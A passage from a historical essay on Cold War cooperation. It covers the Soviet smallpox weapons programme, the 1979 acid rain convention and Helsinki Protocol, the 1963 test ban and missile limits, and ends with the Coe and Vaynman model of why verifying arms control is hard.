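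Soviet leaders may also have thought that the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, and that these may have encouraged the Soviet one. It is hard to know how much the reports influenced Soviet decisions, but without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had ended its own programme.

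### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons work in the early 1970s, as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and hid much of this work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines. The fullest history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former participants and used the few documents available. They conclude that smallpox was among the agents the Soviet military developed as weapons.

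The evidence is much stronger for the programme as a whole than for the smallpox part. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had not kept to the convention, and banned offensive work by decree. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement that promised visits to suspect sites. Physical evidence also comes from the city of Sverdlovsk, where at least 66 people died of anthrax in 1979. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but in 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

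Most public knowledge of the smallpox work comes from insiders. The best known is Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard* (1999) he wrote that the Soviet Union kept tonnes of smallpox for use in war. He also said the strain came from India, where a Soviet team had collected it while helping with smallpox control. If so, the weapons programme got its virus through the eradication effort. Other specialists think Alibek exaggerated, especially about engineered viruses, and Russia has never published records that would establish the quantities.

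Zhdanov may be another link. In the 1970s he chaired a Soviet government council on molecular biology and genetics. His deputy, the microbiologist Igor Domaradskij, wrote in his memoir *Biowarrior* (2003) that the council secretly guided the science of the weapons programme. Domaradskij never defected, so he had no foreign government to please. But the council also had an ordinary public role, and it is unclear how much of the secret work Zhdanov directed.

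Western governments learned a good deal from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 Moscow let American and British experts visit several sites, including Vector, an institute near Novosibirsk. David Kelly, one of the British visitors, later said that a staff member told him Vector was working with smallpox virus, and that its managers would not confirm this. At the time, the WHO's arrangements allowed only one Soviet laboratory, in Moscow, to hold the live virus. More visits followed in 1993 and 1994, but Russia never opened its military laboratories and the process lapsed. Since 2021 the US State Department has formally accused Russia of still having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

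### The Aral Sea outbreak of 1971

In August 1971 a young fisheries scientist came home to Aralsk, a Kazakh port on the Aral Sea, from a research voyage and fell ill with smallpox. Ten people caught the disease. The three who had never been vaccinated, a young woman and two small children, died. Soviet officials sealed off the town and vaccinated nearly 50,000 people within weeks. They did not tell the WHO, although international health rules required them to report smallpox.

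The outbreak became widely known only in 2002, through *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, edited by Jonathan Tucker and Raymond Zilinskas, which includes a translation of the confidential Soviet report. That report concluded that the scientist had caught smallpox ashore, at one of her ship's stops. Alan Zelicoff, an American physician and physicist, argued in the same publication that she had caught it on deck, from virus carried by the wind from Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons.

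Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, supported Zelicoff's explanation in 2001, when he told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox test on the island had caused the outbreak. He is more credible than most witnesses because his account embarrassed his own side, but he was speaking 30 years later, and no records of the test have appeared. Smallpox was still circulating in Afghanistan, so an imported case was also possible. A weapons test seems likelier, but it is not proven. Whatever its cause, the outbreak did not breach the convention, which no one had yet signed. Soviet officials did, however, hide smallpox from the eradication programme their own government had proposed.

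### One virus, two agreements

In the eradication programme, smallpox was an external hazard. Sending vaccine to India weakened neither superpower, and any competent laboratory could test the vaccine, so a partner who sent bad doses would soon be caught. Under the convention, the same virus was a contested technology. A government that secretly kept it as a weapon gained an advantage over its rival, which might not notice for years.

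Twenty years of joint work against the disease did not stop the Soviet cheating. The trust between epidemiologists did not extend to the Soviet military, and there is no reason to think that most of the Soviet doctors in the programme knew about the weapons. The cheating did not wreck the eradication campaign either, because a smallpox-free India benefited Americans just as much whether or not the Soviet Union was honest about its laboratories. In March 1980 the United States publicly questioned the Soviet Union about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, and two months later both countries joined in declaring smallpox eradicated.

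The eradication campaign continued despite the Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that cooperation can continue after a breach, because the Americans knew little about the smallpox weapons at the time. Nobody knows whether Congress would have kept funding the campaign if the breach had come out in 1975.

The two agreements did affect each other in one way. Eradication made the virus a much more powerful weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating and each new generation grew up without immunity. Alibek claimed that Soviet planners saw this as an opportunity. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought enough vaccine for its whole population, again paying for protection that eradication was supposed to have made unnecessary.

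### The last stocks

After eradication, smallpox virus remained in laboratory freezers. In 1978 it infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school. Governments then agreed to gather the remaining samples in fewer places. By 1981 four countries still held them, and by 1984 only two laboratories did, the CDC in Atlanta and a virus institute in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to Vector in 1994. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, who work there, say it did so because handling live virus in Moscow was risky. The WHO now oversees one of the two legal stocks at an institute that once belonged to Biopreparat.

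In 1986 a WHO committee decided that both collections should be destroyed. Scientists first wanted to record the virus's genetic sequence, which Russian researchers did in 1992 and Americans a year later. The WHO set deadlines of 1993, 1999 and 2002 for destroying the stocks, but let each one pass. In 1999 President Bill Clinton reversed an earlier decision to destroy the American stocks, and Russia also wanted to keep its own. The two former enemies have taken the same side on this question, mostly against countries that had smallpox more recently.

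Henderson wanted the virus destroyed. He and other veterans of the campaign thought the risk of an escape outweighed any further benefit from research, and in 2010 a group of independent experts advised the WHO that keeping live virus served no essential public health purpose. Their opponents, including the American army scientist Peter Jahrling, argued that new drugs and vaccines had to be tested against live virus, and that somebody else almost certainly had it too. Kathleen Sebelius, then the American health secretary, made a similar case in the New York Times in 2011. She wrote that the world assumed other countries had given up their samples, and that "no one has ever attempted to verify" it.

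Her argument is the prisoner's dilemma again, though with lower stakes, because a country doesn't need live virus to vaccinate its people. WHO teams can inspect the freezers in Atlanta and at Vector, but they can't search every other freezer in the world, and even honest governments don't always know what they have. In July 2014 workers clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found vials marked "variola", the scientific name for smallpox. The vials dated from the 1950s, and some of the virus was still alive.

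## Acid rain between East and West

Unlike smallpox, which governments could describe as a natural enemy, acid rain came from their own countries' chimneys. In 1979 the United States, Canada and most of Europe signed a treaty on air pollution that drifted across borders, including the Iron Curtain. Talks on nuclear missiles in Europe later broke down, but in 1985 the Soviet Union, most of its allies and much of Western Europe promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent.

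### How sulphur crosses a border

Coal, heavy oil and many nickel and copper ores contain sulphur. Burning or smelting them releases sulphur dioxide, a gas that can stay in the air for several days. Some of it settles directly on leaves and soil, and some turns into sulphuric acid and falls in rain or snow. Clean rain is slightly acid, with a pH of about 5.6. In the 1970s the rain in southern Norway often had a pH near 4.3. Each step down the pH scale is a tenfold increase in acidity, so this rain was about 20 times as acid as clean rain.

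The damage from acid rain depended on the ground. Limestone neutralises acid, but much of Scandinavia has thin soil over granite, which can't. The acid washed calcium and magnesium out of this soil and released aluminium, which harms tree roots and the gills of fish. By the early 1980s more than half the lakes in southern Norway had lost their fish.

Power companies had cleaned the air in smoky cities by building taller chimneys, which sent the sulphur further. Europe's winds blow mostly from the west and south-west, so countries to the north and east received more sulphur than they sent. Wetstone and Rosencranz, in *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983), reported that 70 to 80 percent of the acid falling on Sweden came from abroad. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), the treaty's official anniversary history, includes a calculation of where each country's sulphur came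 from in 2000.

| Country | Sulphur landing there (tonnes) | Share from its own sources | Largest foreign source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 74,300 | 5% | Britain |
| Sweden | 157,000 | 7% | Poland |
| Finland | 103,200 | 11% | Russia |
| Germany | 346,200 | 47% | France |
| Britain | 191,700 | 68% | Spain |

These figures come from a model. The pattern was the same in the 1970s, but the foreign share was smaller because the Nordic countries had not yet cut most of their own sulphur emissions, as they had by 2000.

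Britain emitted about 582,500 tonnes that year. Roughly 131,000 tonnes landed in Britain and 139,000 in other countries, and most of the rest fell into the sea. Britain pays the whole cost of removing a tonne but gets just under half the benefit, assuming a tonne does equal damage wherever it lands. If removing a tonne does £100 of good, Britain gains about £49, so it would turn down a measure that cost £60 even though Europe as a whole would be £40 better off.

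Even if Norway had ended all its own sulphur emissions, 95 percent of the sulphur falling on the country would have remained. It needed other governments to act but had few cuts to offer in return. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish negotiator, admits in the anniversary history that some delegations questioned how much the Nordic countries dominated the talks.

### The Soviet search for a subject

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article called "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe". He showed that rain and lakes had become much more acidic over the previous decade and blamed Europe's growing sulphur emissions. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), when Sweden raised this at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly Western industrial countries,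 other delegates thought sulphur was a local problem that tall chimneys could solve. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, changed their minds by pointing out that radioactive fallout from Chinese bomb tests had already crossed continents.

Eleven countries then measured sulphur and modelled its movements. They drew up tables of who was polluting whom, which became known as "blame matrices". In 1977 they concluded that emissions elsewhere in Europe measurably affected the air in every European country. A good deal of the sulphur came from the Soviet bloc, which had no members in the OECD.

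Soviet leaders, meanwhile, wanted an agreement and cared little about its subject. The Soviet Union and its allies had stayed away from the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm because Sweden refused visas to the East Germans. But in 1975 the two blocs signed the Helsinki Final Act, which recognised Europe's post-war borders and called for cooperation on several subjects, including the environment. Soviet leaders then proposed a series of high-level European conferences, which several Western governments dismissed as propaganda.

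Valentin Sokolovsky, a senior Soviet environmental official, writes in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that Soviet experts searched the Stockholm and Helsinki papers for a topic the West could not easily refuse, and settled on acid rain. A Soviet institute had found that several times as much sulphur blew into the European part of the country as blew west out of it. The institute put the damage to farming in the western regions at more than $150 million a year. These estimates suited Soviet diplomacy, but the prevailing winds make it believable that more sulphur blew in than out.

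Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Norway's environment minister, visited the Soviet Union in early 1978. The two sides agreed that Norway would propose a convention, since Western governments distrusted Soviet proposals, and that the Soviet Union would secure its allies' support. Arne Kaijser, in *Combatting "Acid Rain"*, calls this an "unexpected alliance". Britain, France and West Germany opposed the convention. British delegates doubted that acid rain crossed borders at all, until early results from the new monitoring network made that position hard to defend.

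The environment was a convenient subject for both blocs. Björkbom thinks that few of the governments that welcomed the Soviet proposal had urgent environmental aims. They wanted to keep talking, and this subject posed little danger to the balance of power. Success on acid rain is therefore weak evidence of whether governments could cooperate on subjects they avoided because those subjects affected that balance.

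The historian Rachel Rothschild, whose *Poisonous Skies* (2019) draws on archives across Europe, gives more weight to the scientists. She argues that Norway's partnerships with researchers in the communist countries during the 1970s laid the foundation for the later agreements and helped to ease tensions. Her first claim fits the record well, since the monitoring network was running two years before the treaty. The effect on wider relations is harder to see. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan six weeks after the signing, and the governments grew more hostile while their scientists continued to exchange data.

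### The convention and its monitoring network

On 13 November 1979, 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed the United Nations' *Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1979) in Geneva. The Nordic countries had wanted firm cuts. Western governments objected, partly because they did not believe the East would carry them out. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia also objected because they were unsure they could make the cuts. The signatories promised only to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent" air pollution. The treaty set no targets and, according to a footnote, has no rule on liability for damage. The Soviet Union was the first to ratify it, in May 1980.

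In 1977 European governments set up a joint programme, known as EMEP, to track how pollutants move across the continent. Stations in each country measured sulphur in air and rain. A centre in Norway checked the chemical measurements, and two others, one in Norway and one in Moscow, combined emissions data with weather records to work out how much sulphur from each country reached the others.

The calculation needs a map of where the emissions start. The Soviet government refused to supply one because it would have shown where the country's power stations and heavy industry were. So the convention let countries report either their emissions for each square of a grid or the flow of pollutants across their borders. The Moscow centre calculated the spread of pollution inside the Soviet Union and passed on only the amounts that crossed each 150-kilometre stretch of the western border, at intervals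 of six hours or less. Sokolovsky suspects that the Americans were no more willing to hand over a detailed map of their own.

Foreign scientists therefore could not redo the Soviet sulphur calculation from the beginning. They could still measure the sulphur that reached stations in Finland or Norway, so Moscow could not have hidden a large error for long, though it might have hidden a small one. Some Eastern governments were slow to let foreign experts visit their stations, and laboratories sent in late or incomplete data. The results became easier to compare after the laboratories checked their measurements against each other in joint tests. Rough figures were enough for sulphur because a country that understated its emissions by a tenth gained no military advantage, whereas an arms inspector would need to know exactly how many missiles a country had and where they were.

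### Thirty percent, and the countries that refused

In 1980 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was seriously threatening Europe's forests, and the West German press soon published many photographs of dying trees. Grennfelt and colleagues write that the alarms were often exaggerated and that researchers had difficulty showing that acid alone was to blame. But voters were frightened, so in 1982 the West German government, which had been one of the main opponents of the convention, became a leading supporter of cuts.

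In June 1983 Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that every country cut its sulphur emissions by 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. Canada, which received a lot of American sulphur, invited like-minded ministers to Ottawa the following March, and ten governments formed the "30% Club". At Munich in June 1984 the Soviet Union supported the cut on condition that it could count the sulphur crossing its borders instead of its total emissions.

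Soviet motives are in dispute. According to Sokolovsky, the decision rested mostly on calculations of cost and emissions. Engineers had found that equipment to strip sulphur from the smoke at a power station in Ryazan would cost too much, but existing plans to replace coal and oil with natural gas would cut emissions in the European part of the country by at least 43 percent by 1993. Björkbom thinks that Moscow wanted to divide NATO. The United States was about to station new missiles in West Germany, and many of the people protesting against them also cared about forests. Björkbom saw Sokolovsky interrupt a meeting to consult his allies, after which nearly all of them dropped their opposition, though he can only infer the reason. The two explanations are compatible, since Moscow could make the promise for political effect at no extra cost.

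In July 1985, 21 countries signed the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1985), usually called the Helsinki Protocol. It required each country to reduce "their national annual sulphur emissions or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30 percent by 1993, and report its emissions every year. It set no penalty for missing the target.

The United States, Britain and Poland refused to sign the protocol, as did several smaller polluters. A chapter in the anniversary history lists Czechoslovakia among the absentees, but its signature is on the protocol, which it ratified in 1986. The United States and Britain argued that no science justified a 30 percent cut. They were right, as Björkbom concedes. The figure came from a rough calculation that fitting every power station with the best equipment, which removes 80 to 95 percent of the sulphur,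 would cut most countries' totals by about 30 percent. It was not based on how much acid lakes or forests could tolerate. Poland ran on coal and doubted that it could make the cut.

The split did not follow the Cold War blocs. Two leading NATO members and a Warsaw Pact member stayed out, while the Soviet Union, West Germany and Canada signed. Wind, fuel and money explain the split better than ideology does.

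### Self-made and uncontested

Calling acid rain a common enemy, as polio was, is misleading because some countries' pollution harmed others. British power stations acidified Norwegian lakes, and Soviet smelters polluted Finland. The damage fell unequally, so one country often had to pay for a remedy that benefited another. A government that cleaned its chimneys gave away much of the benefit, whereas one that vaccinated its children against polio kept most of it. Governments were therefore tempted to leave the effort to others, as they are with missiles.

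But the stakes were much lower. Acid rain was a self-made but uncontested hazard. The rivals' own activities caused it, but neither side wanted the pollution as a means of power over the other. Soviet strength relied on electricity but not on the sulphur released in generating it, so a power station that switched to gas or fitted a filter could supply the same arms factories as before. A missile is different because its ability to harm the other side is the reason for having it.

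Cheating was also tolerable. If West Germany had fitted filters and the Soviet Union had secretly done nothing, West Germany would have lost some money and received more Soviet sulphur than Moscow had promised, but it would have kept the cleaner air from its own cuts and been no less able to defend itself. Governments could therefore accept a treaty with self-reported figures and no penalties, which would have been reckless for nuclear weapons. Gases that destroy the ozone layer pose the same type of problem.

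The military rivalry still hindered cooperation at one point, when Soviet officials refused to reveal where their industry was. They wanted to protect this information rather than the pollution itself, and letting countries report the pollution flowing across their borders resolved the dispute.

### How much the treaty cut

Every party to the Helsinki Protocol met the target. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, reports that the parties together cut sulphur emissions by more than half between 1980 and 1993, and that eleven of them cut emissions by at least 60 percent. Across Europe, sulphur dioxide is now at least 80 percent below its peak. These figures don't show how much the treaty contributed, because some countries outside it made similar cuts.

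Much of the fall in sulphur emissions had other causes. France built nuclear power stations after the 1973 oil crisis, and their share of its electricity rose from about a quarter in 1980 to about two thirds in 1985. Britain dropped its resistance after the government had defeated the coal miners' union and could open up the energy industry, and it joined a stricter sulphur protocol in 1994. The United States never signed the Helsinki Protocol, but a 1990 law set a target of cutting sulphur dioxide emissions to 40 percent below their 1980 level. In Eastern Europe emissions fell little in the 1980s, even in countries that had signed, and dropped steeply only when heavy industry collapsed around 1990. By 1993 emissions in European Russia were 50.3 percent below their 1980 level. Sokolovsky credits the gas plans, but the economic collapse must have contributed.

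Marc Levy argues in *European acid rain* (1993) that the treaty worked through "tote-board diplomacy", named after the boards that show how much each donor has pledged to a charity appeal. Governments announced targets and published their progress side by side, which embarrassed the laggards and helped environment ministers in arguments at home. Levy argues that this led governments to make larger cuts than they would have made alone. The Netherlands, for example, had to prove that it could make a 30 percent cut before Canada would invite it to Ottawa. But such pressure works best on governments whose voters care about the ranking, and few Eastern governments fit that description in the 1980s.

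Economists disagree about whether the Helsinki Protocol reduced emissions. Several studies compared European countries that ratified it with those that didn't and found no significant effect. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, thought this comparison unfair because the two groups were already on different paths and policies could spread from one to the other. For each country that ratified, she built a "synthetic" counterpart, a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol whose emissions had moved in the same way before 1980. The ratifiers were emitting 23 percent less than their counterparts by 1985 and 22 percent less by 1990.

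So the whole gap had opened by the year governments signed the protocol. Isaksen argues that governments anticipated the protocol and started early because the 1979 convention had already made sulphur the target. When she used 1987, the year the protocol came into force, as the starting date, the estimated effect was small and statistically insignificant. Her method also can't rule out that some governments signed because their emissions were about to fall. For example, a synthetic France built from emissions before 1980 doesn't account for reactors that France had ordered but not yet switched on.

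She also left out Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and the former Soviet republics, because the upheavals around 1990 would have hidden any effect of the treaty, so her result doesn't cover most of the Eastern side. The treaty may have cut Western signatories' sulphur emissions by as much as a fifth, or by very little, and it probably barely changed Soviet emissions. Finus and Tjøtta, in a study that Isaksen reviews, found that even the stricter targets of 1994 were close to what each country would have chosen in its own interest.

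In *Smokestack Diplomacy* (2001), Robert Darst follows Soviet and post-Soviet environmental policy from the late 1960s onwards and finds that cooperation worked best where environmental and economic interests overlapped. The conversion to gas was a clear example. Counting flows across the border made the promise even easier to keep, because a country could meet its target by cutting emissions near its western frontier, or by moving production east, without reducing its total by 30 percent. Prevailing winds carried most Soviet sulphur east, so only a small part of the country's emissions crossed the western border.

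The choice mattered most to people living near the smelters of the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west of Russia. *Sierra* magazine's *No Friends to the Fir* (1991) quotes a Finnish member of parliament saying that the plants there released three times as much sulphur as all of Finland. Finns had welcomed Mikhail Gorbachev's promise to deal with the plants, but by 1991 they were beginning to doubt it. Darst found that the Soviet successor states mostly acted only when foreigners paid. Norway offered money to modernise the smelter at Nikel, a few kilometres from the Norwegian border, but the plant kept running until December 2020.

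## Limits on nuclear tests and missiles

Sulphur was a by-product of making electricity, so governments could cut sulphur emissions and keep the electricity. Radioactive fallout was a by-product of testing nuclear weapons, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain similarly gave up the tests that spread fallout but continued testing underground. Limits on the missiles that would carry the weapons came nine years later.

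### Fallout

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric explosions by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. The most powerful American test, at Bikini Atoll in early March 1954, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. Fallout from large tests also travelled round the world and came down in rain. It contained strontium-90, which passes from grass to cows to milk and is stored in bone because it resembles calcium. In 2001 an American government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

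The Atomic Energy Commission, which made and tested American weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, but protests spread around the world. President Dwight Eisenhower complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on Washington to do the same. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped that autumn and began to negotiate a permanent ban. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers set off more than 200 bombs in 1961 and 1962.

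### Three inspections or seven

Aircraft could collect debris from an atmospheric test outside the testing country's borders, but an underground test might show up only as a tremor. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to assess what a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect. According to Burr and Montford, they concluded that it would detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and nine out of ten underground tests as small as five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The posts could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so settling a doubtful case would require an inspection on site.

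American negotiators first wanted 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union, so that inspectors could sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors, but later came down to between eight and ten, and then to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, usually offered three. He withdrew the offer in late 1961 and renewed it in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the official documents, describes two informal conversations, without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets believed afterward that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and that only two of them had to be in places without earthquakes.

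Four extra visits a year would have roughly doubled the chance of catching secret tests if inspectors had picked tremors at random. The first American request implies about 100 unexplained tremors a year, so seven visits would have had a 7 percent chance of catching a single secret test, and three visits a 3 percent chance. For a series of ten secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would have been about 53 percent with seven visits and 27 percent with three. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious tremors first. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on verifying limits on AI, argues that neither number came from seismology and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The arithmetic supports this view, since it gives no reason for drawing the line at either number.

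Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. He had some grounds for this, because Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". But Khrushchev also had a weakness to hide, and wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Soviet Union would have had this reason to refuse even if it had conducted no secret tests.

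When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out any inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the Americans had proposed several times. They agreed on it in ten days and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

### What the treaty left alone

The treaty covered the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that underground tests in both countries sometimes vented radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders. A "gentlemen's agreement" spared both governments public criticism for these possible breaches. Leaks gave neither side a military advantage,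 so there was little to punish.

American military chiefs had opposed a complete ban because they wanted superiority "in all areas of nuclear weapons technology". They accepted the limited treaty once President John F. Kennedy's administration met their conditions on continued testing, and officials began preparing larger underground tests the month it was signed. From then until testing ended in the early 1990s, the United States carried out about 700 more tests and the Soviet Union nearly 500. The United States tested more often in the rest of the 1960s than in the 1950s. The treaty prevented some research, such as studies of how a nuclear burst at high altitude would affect missile defences, but it did not stop either country from designing new warheads.

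Fallout was therefore a shared hazard that the rivals could remove without giving up much. It came from their own weapons tests, which they could continue underground. Compliance with the treaty was also easy to check. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health and say it also helped the superpowers develop nuclear weapons by making underground testing routine.

The treaty was also meant to restrain countries outside the US-Soviet rivalry. Kennedy feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers and hoped that a ban would put pressure on China, which had not yet tested a bomb. China thought the treaty was aimed at it and refused to sign, as did France, and both later carried out atmospheric tests. The superpowers agreed partly because they gave up little, while the treaty hindered newcomers and so protected their shared lead.

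### A joint measurement in 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Seismologists can estimate an explosion's size from the tremor, but the hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of the energy than the rock under Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet bomb therefore produced a stronger tremor than an American bomb of the same size. The Reagan administration said that some Soviet tests had probably broken the limit, while many seismologists thought the administration had not allowed enough for the difference in rock.

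In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured one of the other's tests. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The Americans preferred to use a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred distant seismometers. The two sides used both methods on the same explosions, which let them check one against the other, and the results fitted the seismologists' explanation.

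The two governments agreed on new inspection rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The rules allowed the host to add equipment that stopped the cable from picking up other information about the bomb. These precautions were needed even though the limit allowed almost any warhead either military still wanted to test. The experiment is good evidence that rivals can measure each other's weapons when the question is narrow, such as whether one explosion was above 150 kilotons. It is weaker evidence on whether they would accept inspectors looking for unannounced tests, which was the problem in 1963.

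### The freeze that failed and the limits that followed

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their long-range bombers and missiles, and their missile defences, at existing levels. Each government would declare the factories that made its missiles and space rockets. It would announce every launch, let foreign observers look at the vehicle beforehand, and explain what each space rocket was for, so that nobody could stockpile space rockets and turn them into missiles.

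The Soviet Union refused the inspections. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of why governments can limit some weapons and not others, found that American officials had doubts too. According to one internal paper, inspecting the parts of missiles that carry warheads "might disclose sensitive US information". Officials privately concluded that inspecting such factories would not serve American interests, while their negotiators kept proposing the inspections in public.

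The two governments made their first agreements on long-range missiles in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of launchers for five years, at about 1,600 on land for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States, with further limits for submarines. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. Neither agreement required inspections. Each side monitored compliance with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's.

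A missile defence around one country gives its rival a reason to build enough missiles to get through it, so limiting defences can help restrain both. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that President Richard Nixon's administration wanted the treaty limiting missile defences for several reasons, including a competitive advantage over Moscow. Large defences need large radars, which satellites could find during the years they took to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in a place the treaty did not allow. Moscow denied the breach for six years before admitting it.

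The 1972 limits on launchers did not cover the most important change of the period, multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry warheads to several separate targets. The United States had begun deploying them in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Each side had proposed a ban that the other was sure to reject. The United States wanted on-site inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban production but allow tests, so that it could catch up with what the Americans had already learned. Satellite images showed how many silos each side had, but not how many warheads each missile carried.

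Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads on each missile, it would need only 200 and could keep 800 in reserve. A cap on missiles without a cap on warheads can therefore make a surprise attack more tempting. In practice, submarines made such an attack suicidal, because nobody could find them all. But the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled between 1970 and 1980, and the Soviet number roughly tripled, while the number of launchers changed much less.

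Negotiators later found ways to account for warheads hidden inside a missile's nose cone. The SALT II treaty of 1979 counted each missile as carrying as many warheads as its type had carried in flight tests, which the other side could track. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both sides mostly kept to it for several years. The START treaty of 1991 allowed inspectors to count the warheads on selected missiles, and the host could cover the warheads to hide their design as long as inspectors could still count them.

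### Why checking is dangerous for honest governments

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) addresses the general problem behind these disputes. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to keep the same relative strength and spend less. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each fears the other will cheat, but a government can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors look. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments often refuse because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to count. Inspectors may learn where a base is vulnerable, how many other weapons are there, or how badly the army maintains them, and the inspecting side could use this information in a war.

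An agreement therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side does better by exploiting what it learns. Coe and Vaynman model this trade-off, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose a government that starts a secret weapons programme has a 20 percent chance each year of completing it. The programme costs 1 a year, and success is worth 30 more to the government than the agreement's collapse, so a year of cheating brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5.

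Suppose also that the agreement is worth 10 to this government, again compared with its collapse. The agreement ends if the programme succeeds, because everyone can then see the weapon, or if the other side detects the programme first. If the yearly chance of detection is τ, the expected loss from cheating is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 2 + 8τ. Cheating is not worthwhile if this loss is at least 5, which requires τ to be at least 37.5 percent.

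Suppose that any access good enough to raise the yearly chance of catching cheating above 50 percent would reveal so many other secrets that the inspecting side would prefer to break the agreement and attack, or start building. An agreement could then work if the chance is between 37.5 and 50 percent. If inspections expose more secrets and the ceiling drops to 30 percent, no level of inspection is both strict enough and safe enough. If satellites alone give a 40 percent chance, the two sides don't need inspectors. If no secrets are at stake, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because a government could allow more access.

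Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on several historical cases. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, and spies could see them on the slipway. Checking air and land forces would have required inspectors. British officials opposed inspections because they feared revealing how small their stocks of war material were, which might have made their ally France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. They were hiding weakness rather than a secret build-up, much as Khrushchev did 30 years later.

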